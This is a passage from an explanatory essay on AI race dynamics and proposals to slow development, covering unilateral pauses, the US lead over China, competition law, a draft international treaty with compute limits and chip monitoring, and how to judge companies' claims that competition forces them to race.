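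Public pressure may seem to have achieved little partly because few people have funded it. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that people in AI safety put too much effort into gaining influence inside the companies. Coefficient Giving, by far the field's largest funder, has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Mowshowitz adds that public pressure and inside influence can help each other. He grants Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may not happen and people should prepare for that, but expects moderate versions of SURA to do more good than harm even without one.

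#### Is it wrong to race, whatever the odds?

Some supporters of stopping don't think the decision should depend on *p*. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, appeals to a principle he learned from Alexander's own essays: act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Anyone who believes they are the good ones can use Plan C to justify racing. Buterin sees little practical difference between Plan C and a cruder plan for America to dominate everyone else.

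This is a good objection to Plan C as a general rule. It doesn't show that every company is equally careless, or that a particular company would make things safer by leaving. Alexander replied that he favours bargains in which everyone wins, which is why he puts a mutual pause first. The two disagree about what to do if bargaining fails.

Häggström also supports SURA. He thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. His principle gives a company a strong reason not to cause the disaster itself. But if a rival is a month behind and would cause the same disaster, the company's withdrawal delays it by about a month. People who accept the principle can still disagree about whether they would do more good by staying inside the company.

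*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a compromise. One company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and invites others to join. If they don't, it resumes the research. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, so it doesn't have to negotiate every detail first. The plan lowers *x*, because if it fails, a careful company loses some of its lead but stays in the race. But a rival that expects the company to give up after a month can wait instead of joining. Irving also warns that a promise to pause *if others do* isn't necessarily easier to get, since companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals intend.

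### How far ahead is the leader?

Countries have more room to slow down than companies do. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead of China in raw capability. If American companies halted, it thinks China would take about a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that Americans discovered. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that an American pause might gain only about six months.

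The AI Futures Project's figures allow a rough calculation. If the lead is six months and China would need twelve to close it alone, China's unaided pace is about half of America's current pace. The United States could then develop AI at half its current speed without losing its lead. This is optimistic, because Chinese companies could copy new American advances for as long as American companies kept making them. Still, the calculation suggests that slowing down would shrink the lead much more slowly than halting.

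Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that months are the wrong measure of America's lead. America has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. One leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. America could therefore lose part of its lead and regain it. Parrack also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. His argument is weaker if China pools its computers, or if export controls on chips fail during the slowdown.

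A shorter lead over rivals would make a safe slowdown harder. In Gan's model, cutting the permitted delay from a year to six months raises the minimum productivity needed from safety research from 57 per cent of the fitted level to about 72 per cent.

The time available depends heavily on who takes part:

| Who stops | Time before the next developer catches up |
|---|---|
| One leading company | Less than a month, if CA23 is right about Anthropic |
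| All American companies | Six months (Scher and colleagues) to a year (AI Futures Project) |
| The United States and China | A couple of years (Scher and colleagues) |
| Nearly every country | Years, potentially decades |

### Getting rivals to slow down together

AI companies could reach an agreement to slow down most quickly among themselves, but American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a safety justification may not help. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices led to dangerous buildings. AI companies could ask the Justice Department to say in advance that it wouldn't sue, but private parties could still sue. Congress could exempt such an agreement. Even a legal agreement might not last. The AI Futures Project expects that companies could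 reduce risk step by step if they all trusted the same outside assessors, but any one of them could break away and restart the race.

A national law avoids both problems, since it binds every company in the country and competitors don't have to agree to it. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government would need little preparation to require companies to slow down today. A US slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal.

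The government doesn't want such a law. On 19 November, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. He may be right about China, but his argument is against America pausing alone, not against finding out whether China would pause too.

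More than 1,000 AI company employees asked for something closer to that in the letter they signed in July. According to CBS News, the signatories included Amodei, executives at Meta and researchers at OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A government could do this without slowing development now, and would then have the choice to slow it later.

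Lifland favours an early pause, which would go further and which he thinks would also help convince China that America is serious. If China still seemed determined to race after hard negotiation, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. This would test Bessent's claim, but America would give up some of its lead.

#### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition, open to any country, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people could develop it safely.

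The draft limits training runs by how many calculations they use. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would face no controls. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could go on using it, but nobody could legally train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose because, they say, nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous.

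The coalition would enforce this mainly by controlling chips:

1. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
2. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Few companies make them, which helps.
3. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
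4. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

Sixteen H100 chips would take roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so a small hidden group of chips isn't much use for a banned training run. Someone could hide several groups, but would have to connect them or wait a long time.

Better methods are a bigger problem, because they let developers build a more capable model with the same number of calculations. The draft also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. But an idea is much easier to hide than a building full of chips. A ban on research also gives governments a power they could abuse.

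Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up America's lead and some of AI's benefits, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would create some risk of authoritarian control. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Countries that broke the rules could face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different agreement, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. The agreement would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Openness makes cheating easier to notice and reduces the benefit of racing, but any country outside the agreement could use the research too. Scher and colleagues' ban on research would avoid this problem, but inspectors would have more to police.

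### Telling an obstacle from an excuse

Competition makes it harder to slow down, but it is also a convenient excuse. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race because it would happen without him. Every competitor could say the same, and each would be partly right because the others are racing too. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in June that slowing down unilaterally could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) accepts that people should take the company's warnings seriously, but not use them as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

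A reader can first check whether a company supports enforceable rules that would bind everyone, including itself. A company that is only afraid of being overtaken should welcome such rules, because its competitors would have to slow down too. Competition law is no excuse for withholding support, since companies are free to ask a legislature for a rule that they couldn't lawfully agree on in private. The company should support a specific rule with inspections and penalties, and its lobbyists and trade associations should act in line with that support. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, says that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

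Amodei does fairly well on the first part of this test. He has asked for specific legal rules, including mandatory outside testing and a waiting period much longer than Anthropic's own 14 days. But Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period without guarantees that competitors will do the same. That condition would be easier to judge if Anthropic said exactly which guarantees would be enough. Altman and Brockman's proposal is still too vague to judge this way.

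Supporting regulation isn't proof of good faith either. A large company might favour an expensive licence because smaller competitors couldn't afford it. It helps to check whether the rule would slow the company proposing it.

The obstacle should also be big enough to justify the conclusion. A lead of several months is a good reason not to halt alone for five years, but it is a poor reason to refuse a two-week delay and no reason to refuse to develop inspection methods. When a government says a rival won't cooperate, a reader can ask what the government offered and how the rival answered.

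It also helps to check how well the people who cite a rival as a reason not to slow down protect their own models. Parrack says the leading companies aren't on track to secure their models against a state, and would probably need government help to do it. If China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead gives America very little lead while China gets a more capable model sooner.
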